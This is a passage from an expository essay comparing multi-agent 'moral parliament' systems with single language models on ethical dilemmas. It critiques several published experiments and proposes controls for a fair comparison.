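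With three theories, the threshold for one depends on how the remaining weight is divided between the other two. In the sacrifice case, the threshold varies a great deal.

| Where the rest of the weight goes | The sacrifice wins if deontology has less than |
|---|---|
| All to utilitarianism | 0.53 |
| Half to each | 0.40 |
| All to virtue ethics | 0.18 |

Below a weight of 0.18, the sacrifice wins however the other two theories divide the rest, and above 0.53 it always loses. It wins under about 61% of all possible sets of weights. The calculation treats every set as equally plausible, including ones that nobody would defend, so 61% is not the probability that the sacrifice is right.

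A builder should test the scores in the same way as the weights. If the virtue ethicist's scores were swapped, to 0.6 for the sacrifice and 0.8 for the refusal, the refusal would win by 0.60 to 0.57 with equal weights. A language model's scores can easily vary by that much between runs, so a builder should collect each score several times and report how often the verdict changes. Rethink Priorities' examples show why the analysis should also cover the aggregation rule.

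With five people at risk in Ecoffet and Lehman's three-option trolley problem, variance voting picks the compromise across half the range of credences, so two people with quite different views can accept the result without settling their disagreement. In the sacrifice case, however, a user who puts deontology somewhere between 35% and 45%, and divides the rest evenly, has a range that includes the threshold, so the result could go either way. Adding decimal places to the credences won't help this user, who would do better to look for a third option or admit that the parliament hasn't decided.

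## Comparison with a single model told to weigh the theories

The most natural single-model baseline is to describe the theories to one language model, state the credence in each, and ask it what to do. This takes one call to the model, while AMULED needs five for every decision and debates can need dozens, so a parliament has to perform better by enough to justify the extra calls. Ouwerx and colleagues, Dubey and colleagues and several other teams have compared a group of agents with a single model, but they didn't give the single model a list of theories with credences.

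### The case for separate agents

Ouwerx and colleagues list five advantages of a machine parliament. Two of them, speed and low cost, are advantages over a panel of human judges, but a single model would be even faster and cheaper. The other three are that a parliament considers more perspectives, is harder to game, and gives more detailed evaluations. Supporters can add that a parliament's weights can be inspected.

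One argument for using separate agents is that each theory is considered fully. Suppose a nurse asks whether to report a colleague who takes leftover painkillers home. A single model might decide early that the nurse should, then write a short paragraph for each theory explaining how it supports that answer. A separate Kantian agent can't adjust its answer to match the utilitarian agent's, because it hasn't read that answer.

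But the nurse could also tell one model to write the best case for each theory before it reaches a verdict. The remaining difference from a parliament is that the model would write its Kantian case after reading its own utilitarian one. That could matter, since in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates GPT-4.1 often adopted a verdict it had just read. Still, this difference is much smaller than the one between a parliament and a model that never considers Kant.

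The effect of each theory's weight is easiest to check when a formula combines the agents' scores. In the case of sacrificing one person to save several, anyone can check that the verdict changes when deontology's weight passes 0.4. If a single model's prompt includes "deontology: 45%", nobody can see how the number affects the verdict. However, this advantage comes from the formula, not from having several agents. One model can score an option under three theories and pass the scores to the same formula. Agents that debate until they agree also lack the advantage, because they have no visible weights.

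A builder can also measure how a single model responds to credences by raising deontology's credence from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, asking the same question each time, and recording where the verdict changes. If the verdict never changes on a question where the theories clearly conflict, the credences probably don't affect it.

The argument about gaming depends on the agents making independent mistakes. Suppose a misleading answer fools each of three evaluators 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools at least two of them only 2.8% of the time. If the evaluators are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, it fools all three 10% of the time, the same rate as for a single evaluator. Delegates that share a model will probably fall somewhere in between, and finding out where requires testing them on the same misleading answers.

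A deontological score of 0.1 and a utilitarian score of 0.9 give more detail than an overall score of 0.5, but a single model can also supply both scores if asked. Most of these arguments therefore support considering the theories one at a time, and only the first and third give any reason to use separate agents.

### Judging answers without an answer key

Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so researchers can't compare a moral parliament with a single model by counting how many each gets right. They use other measures, but a system that reasons badly can score well on any of them.

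| Measure | How to apply it | How a poor system could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Compare its verdicts with survey answers | Repeat popular opinion, including popular prejudices |
| Expert ratings | Ask philosophers to score its reasoning | Write long answers in the style of a philosophy paper |
| Consistency | Ask the same question in different words | Give the same verdict whatever the facts |
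| Coverage of considerations | Check its answer against a list of relevant points | Mention everything and weigh nothing |
| Usefulness to a reader | Ask people whether it helped them think | Be pleasant and interesting to talk to |

Agreement with people is a particularly awkward measure for a parliament, because one that faithfully represents a user with 60% credence in a strict deontology should often disagree with the public. Usefulness can conflict with the other measures too. Someone who wants to make up their own mind may learn more from two one-sided speeches than from a balanced verdict.

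Some questions about a parliament have correct answers because they concern its procedure rather than ethics. Ouwerx and colleagues want their system to ignore how finely a theory is divided, to respond to credences and stakes, and to avoid comparing different theories' scales. A tester can check the first two directly. If the user splits a 30% credence in deontology between two identical deontologists, the verdict should stay the same. If the credence in deontology rises from 30% to 60%, the system shouldn't switch away from an option that deontology favours. The tester can run the same tests on a single model, and neither test requires deciding whether deontology is true.

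### Forty examples for one side

The only experiment on the Automated Parliament is an unfair comparison. Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They showed three 2023 chatbots (Claude, Bard and ChatGPT) the 40 scored answers that include the sacrifice case, then had them score 20 new answers under deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. For the baseline, the same chatbots scored the 20 answers without first seeing the 40 examples and, according to the text, gave each answer only one score.

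The measure was squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the chatbot's score and the score that people chose for each of the 60 combinations of answer and theory. Lower is better, and a perfect evaluator gets 0.

| | Claude | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's evaluators | 2.98 | 3.39 | 3.78 |
| Single-score baseline, as reported | 4.60 | 12.23 | 10.6 |
| Baseline, recalculated from the appendix | 5.00 | 12.18 | 5.28 |

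Ouwerx and colleagues report an average improvement of 57.3% and call this strong evidence that evaluators for several theories are more aligned with human ethics than evaluators that give a single score. But one score can't match three different targets. For example, one of the test questions asks whether a harmless lie is okay, and the sample answer is no. The target scores for that answer are 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. A single score x has an error of

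(x − 1)² + (x − 0.1)² + (x − 0.8)²

The error is lowest when x is the average of the three targets, about 0.63, and even then it is 0.45. Doing the same for all 20 answers gives a minimum of 2.77. So about 60% of the error reported for Claude's baseline was unavoidable, while the parliament's evaluators could in principle have reached 0.

The same calculation also reflects poorly on the parliament. Its lowest error was 2.98, so a single score chosen perfectly would have beaten all three sets of evaluators, despite its handicap. Much cruder methods come close. Giving every answer 0.8 under every theory produces an error of 3.66, which is better than the 3.78 from ChatGPT's evaluators. Someone who never read the test questions, and always gave each theory's average score from the 40 examples, would get 3.86. Claude's evaluators clearly learned more than these averages, but ChatGPT's hardly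 did.

The examples also showed the chatbots what to score. Ten of the 20 sample answers reject the act in question, such as lying on a CV or exploiting vulnerable people for profit. Without examples, Bard gave most of these answers very low scores, apparently because it was rating the act rather than the answer that condemned it. According to the appendix, these ten answers accounted for 10.30 of Bard's total error of 12.18. With the examples, the error on them fell to 2.55, so most of the parliament's largest gain came from correcting this mistake.

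The baseline may not have given single scores. The appendix lists three baseline scores per answer, one for each theory, and the errors calculated from them don't match the reported ones. The discrepancy is small for Bard but large for ChatGPT, whose recalculated error is about half the published one. On the recalculated figures, ChatGPT's evaluators improved on the baseline by 28%, not the reported 64.3%. If the appendix is right, single scores didn't put the baseline at a disadvantage, and the examples are the main remaining difference between the two conditions.

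Neither condition seems to have involved several agents. As the paper describes it, each chatbot scored the answers under all three theories, so the "parliament" was one model given 40 examples. The experiment supports showing a model how you want it to score. A test of separate agents would give the same examples to a single model and to three separate evaluators.

### More agents or more instructions

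AMULED's comparison has a similar problem. Dubey and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o-mini only to act as a moral agent. Over 50 episodes of the milk task, it treated the babies worse than the five theory agents did.

But each theory agent is a single model, and all five did better than the plain agent before their ratings were combined, so the improvement can't have come from consulting several theories. It may have come from the theory agents' prompts, which included descriptions of care, duty and other moral ideas that the plain agent didn't receive.

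A better baseline would be a single model told to weigh all five families, which only requires setting each credence in AMULED's prompt to 0.2. It would use a fifth of the compute. If it avoided the sleeping babies as reliably as AMULED did, the separate agents and the aggregation rule would be unnecessary for this task.

The choice of language model also mattered. In the same five-agent system, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes failed to reach the milk. Dubey and colleagues also found GPT-4o better than GPT-4o-mini at the spatial reasoning. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better with one call to a stronger model than with five calls to a weaker one.

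In *CogniAlign*, Ali, Azam and colleagues (2025) used experts to compare a group of agents with a single model. The agents represent neuroscience, psychology, sociology and evolutionary biology rather than ethical theories. All four judge an act by "survivability", its effect on the ability of individuals and societies to survive. Each agent writes an argument and a rebuttal, and an arbiter then sums up the discussion and gives a verdict. GPT-4o played every role and, by itself, served as the baseline.

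Three researchers with doctoral-level training in moral philosophy and AI ethics rated the answers from 0 to 100 on five measures. The table gives the averages for 60 cases, 54 of which are everyday situations.

| Measure | CogniAlign | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of analysis | 79.4 | 67.2 |
| Breadth of ethical considerations | 67.8 | 75.0 |
| Depth of explanation | 87.8 | 72.8 |
| Consistency | 90.4 | 84.2 |
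| Decisiveness | 94.4 | 63.2 |

CogniAlign did better on four measures but worse on breadth, where several agents would seem to have the clearest advantage. Ali and colleagues attribute this to CogniAlign's reliance on one moral standard. Four agents that all judge an act by its effect on survival can describe many of its consequences without considering promises or rights. GPT-4o was trained on text about many ethical theories and often mentions several of them without being asked.

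In the Heinz dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying, and a pharmacist charges $2,000 for a drug that cost $200 to make. Heinz can raise only half the price, so he steals the drug. GPT-4o gave utilitarian, caring, deontological and legal reasons, then concluded that the verdict depends on one's moral framework. The raters gave its answer 50 for decisiveness. That score seems fair if the question is what Heinz should do. But for someone unsure which framework is correct, the answer describes the problem accurately and leaves out the difficult step of reaching a verdict. GPT-4o might have reached one if the prompt had included the user's credence in each framework.

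CogniAlign scored 80 for decisiveness on the same case, although its arbiter didn't judge whether Heinz was justified. The arbiter's conclusion was that the theft saves a life but may damage trust, and that society should deal with the inequality behind it.

In another dilemma, a village doctor can allow a human sacrifice that a shaman says will end an epidemic. CogniAlign recommended conventional medicine, and GPT-4o recommended pretending to cooperate while secretly undermining the ritual. CogniAlign scored 84 on average and GPT-4o 74. Ali and colleagues chose this case and the Heinz dilemma as their main demonstrations partly because CogniAlign's reasoning on them was richer, so the other 60 cases are better evidence of how the two systems compare.

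Even those results have an obvious alternative explanation, which is that CogniAlign writes nine texts for each question while GPT-4o writes one. The raters were told to ignore length, but that is hard to do when scoring depth of explanation. The description of the rating procedure doesn't mention hiding which system wrote each answer, and an answer that discusses cortisol and kin selection would have been easy to recognise anyway. GPT-4o might have closed most of the gap if prompted to draft an argument, criticise it, and finish with a clear recommendation.

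### What a reader gains from disagreement

Two agents may be useful even when their joint verdict is no better than one model's. *Dinner party conversations with an LLM* (Nguyen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested whether contrasting agents help people think critically about their opinions. One agent reasoned as a utilitarian and the other as a deontologist. They also held opposing values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what motivates people. Both used Socratic questions to draw out the user's assumptions.

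Eight people discussed polarising topics with both this pair and an ordinary single agent. They rated how good, informative and engaging the discussion was and how much the agents simply agreed with them, and they reported whether their opinions had changed. Nguyen also interviewed them. Participants generally thought the discussion with two agents was better, especially on topics they knew little about, but they found the agents robotic and not responsive enough.

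With eight participants, one or two enthusiastic people can shift an average a lot, and Nguyen treats the study as a pilot whose results may not generalise. But a larger sample wouldn't separate the effects of the two ethical theories, the opposing values and the Socratic questions. A single agent that challenged the user and then argued the other side might have done just as well.

The study does raise a question that the other comparisons leave out. One system might give a verdict that matches most ethicists' opinions, while another leaves a user able to explain the best objection to her own view. The second may be more valuable to a person making a decision about her own life, but it would be less valuable to a driverless car, which needs only a verdict.

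### Collecting votes and holding a debate

The largest comparisons use agents without assigned theories, so they can't show whether a utilitarian agent and a Kantian agent together would beat one model. But they do separate the effect of collecting several opinions from the effect of letting the agents discuss them, while a parliament combines the two.

In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes to five models: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and a DeepSeek chat model. The models first voted privately. If they disagreed, they debated until they were unanimous or had completed five rounds, speaking in a random order each round.

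The researchers then compared the votes with human answers to Moral Machine. They calculated how much each of nine attributes, such as being human or obeying the traffic lights, changed the chance that a group would be spared. For example, if the models spared humans 90% of the time and animals 10% of the time, the effect of being human would be 0.8. The final score is the average gap between the models' effects and people's.

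| | Average gap from human preferences |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Qwen) | 0.111 |
| Worst single model (Llama) | 0.373 |
| Average of the five single models | 0.277 |
| The five models' first votes, pooled | 0.209 |
| Decisions after the debate | 0.315 |

Pooling the models' first votes produced decisions closer to human preferences than those of the average single model. This makes sense if the models err in different directions, because some of the errors cancel out. After the debate, the group's decisions were further from human preferences than the average single model's had been before it, even though the number of unanimous dilemmas rose from 364 to 947.

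Todorov and colleagues think the debate replaced nuanced preferences with simple rules such as always saving humans. The gap rose from 0.030 to 0.368 on choices between humans and animals, but fell from 0.112 to 0.005 on gender, so the effect wasn't always bad. After adjusting for the model, the kind of dilemma and the length of the arguments, a model that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote as one that started in the majority.

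Part of the apparent harm comes from how the votes are counted. Suppose four models vote to save the human and one votes to save the animal in every dilemma. The pooled votes favour humans by 80% to 20%, an effect of 0.6. If the majority decides each dilemma, the human is saved every time and the effect is 1, although no model has changed its vote. The debate also produces one decision per dilemma, so one would expect its results to look more extreme than the pooled votes. A majority vote without debate would be a fairer comparison.

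Comparing each model before and after the debate avoids much of this problem and shows less damage. The average gap for a single model rose from 0.277 to 0.313, but only because of Qwen, which went from 0.111 to 0.320. The other four ended slightly closer to people on average. The main loss was therefore diversity. After the debate, all five models had nearly the same preferences, so pooling them no longer cancelled any errors.

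Using Qwen alone would have matched human preferences best, but a builder would have known this only after comparing all five models with people. Without that information, pooling was a good choice and debating was a bad one. Matching human preferences isn't necessarily desirable, though. Todorov and colleagues decline to call the debated decisions morally worse, and many readers will see nothing wrong with always saving humans over animals. The human answers also come from individuals who hadn't discussed the dilemmas with anyone.

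Debate seems to work better on questions with correct answers. Todorov and colleagues report that earlier studies found it improved factual reliability. In one of those studies, from 2025, voting tended to do better on reasoning tasks and consensus on tasks that required knowledge. Even on questions with correct answers, very long debates could reduce accuracy. An agent can prove to the others that a calculation contains a mistake, but it has no comparable way to show them that animals should be valued more highly.

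*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) tested consistency rather than agreement with people. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how strongly they agreed with 90 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements were about helping strangers as much as family and friends, and others about harming someone for the greater good. The models answered alone and in groups of six that talked for four rounds. Each group contained either six copies of one model or one copy of each model.

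To see whether wording affected the answers, Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the scale. "It is right to harm one person to save many" might become "It is wrong to harm one person to save many", with 1 now meaning strong agreement. Someone with a settled opinion should give the same number both times. Most of the models didn't, and their answers about harm sometimes moved to the other side of neutral. The groups shifted in the same way, so discussion didn't make the answers more robust.

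This is one of the better designed comparisons. The single models got the same prompt as the groups, including the statement that they were part of a group, so the only intended difference was the discussion. Each model answered each question 12 times, and the researchers shuffled the speaking order in the groups. The groups used more computation, because a discussion of one statement involved 24 messages and a single model wrote one, but their answers were no more consistent.

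The groups' opinions were also hard to predict from their members' opinions, and often moved towards the ends of the scale. This resembles the drift towards simple rules in the driving dilemmas. In a separate experiment, discussion made groups of identical models more willing to break a moral norm for the greater good. Assigning a theory to each model might prevent this, since a delegate that faithfully represents Kantian ethics has a reason to hold out against the majority. But it might have no effect if the delegates give way as readily as the models in these studies did.

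### Designing a fair test

A fair test would add one feature at a time, so that any improvement has only one likely cause. Comparing a plain model with a full debate changes the theories, the computation and the discussion together. The following sequence separates their effects.

| System | What the model or agents do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | Answers the question | Nothing |
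| Weighing model | Reads the theories and credences, then answers | The theories |
| Step-by-step model | Also writes each theory's case before answering | A full hearing |
| Repeated model | Does the same several times, then takes a majority vote | More computation |
| Separate agents | Judge from one theory each, and a formula combines their judgments | Separation |
| Debating agents | Also read and answer one another before the formula applies | Discussion |

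Every system that uses theory descriptions should get the same ones, word for word. If the Kantian agent gets two pages on Kant and the weighing model gets only his name, a win for the agents is weak evidence that separating the theories helps. Worked examples, which were the Automated Parliament's main advantage over its baseline, should also be the same in every system.

The majority vote is an important control because language models' answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model gives the verdict that most ethicists favour 70% of the time, and its errors are random. A majority of five independent answers would give that verdict about 84% of the time. A parliament of five agents has to beat 84%, because asking the same model five times already achieves that. If the model has a fixed bias, repeated sampling won't remove it, so a parliament that does better has an advantage that voting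 can't provide.

A comparison at equal computation has to count the tokens (words or parts of words) that the agents read as well as those they write. Suppose three agents take three turns each, and every turn is 300 tokens long. They write 2,700 tokens. If the question is 200 tokens long and each agent rereads the whole discussion before speaking, they also read 12,600 tokens. Nine separate answers of the same length would require reading only 1,800 tokens. Reading usually costs less than writing, so the simplest way to balance the systems is to give each the same amount of money to spend and let the cheaper ones take more samples.

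Ouwerx and colleagues propose another useful control that they didn't run, an automated version of My Favourite Theory. It takes the first answer from the delegate with the highest credence and ignores the other delegates. If raters like that answer as much as the parliament's, the other delegates have contributed nothing the raters noticed. Ouwerx and colleagues also suggest automating My Favourite Option by marking each answer as permissible or not under every theory. Both controls would take little extra work because they reuse parts of the parliament.

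The theories need to disagree about the test cases, unlike the case of the sleeping babies. Some cases should also have a good compromise that isn't on the list of options, because debating agents can't show that they are better at finding one if they have to choose from a fixed list. Testers should run each case with several sets of credences, because a system that gives the same answer to a convinced utilitarian and a convinced Kantian isn't weighing the theories.

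For the ratings, experts could read two answers to the same case and choose the better one without knowing which system wrote each. A separate model could hide the source by rewriting every answer in the same format and at the same length, but someone would have to check that the rewriting preserved the arguments. If experts really prefer one system 60% of the time, a test needs roughly 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Two hundred ratings of the same ten cases wouldn't be enough, because they would mostly measure opinions about those cases.

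Experts may also prefer whichever answer agrees with them, so they should write down their own verdict and favourite theory before reading the answers. If Kantian raters prefer the parliament only when it reaches a Kantian verdict, their ratings are weak evidence about its reasoning. The experts could judge separately whether an answer represented each theory accurately, whether it left out an important consideration, and whether it would help someone who was unsure. Asking ordinary readers to explain the best objection to their own view, before and after reading an answer, would measure its usefulness more directly than asking whether they enjoyed it.

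The comparison should use more than one current model. Ouwerx and colleagues used chatbots from 2023, and AMULED and CogniAlign both used OpenAI models from 2024. A stronger model may be better at weighing five theories in one answer, which would make separate agents less useful, but it may also be better at sticking to one theory, which would make them more useful. We can't tell from older results which effect is larger.

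Finally, the testers should decide in advance which measure matters most. CogniAlign did better on decisiveness but worse on breadth, so a study that reported only one of these would have given a very different impression. A hospital that needs a decision tonight may care more about a clear verdict, while a person with a week to think about a hard choice may care more about breadth and could reasonably prefer the other system.
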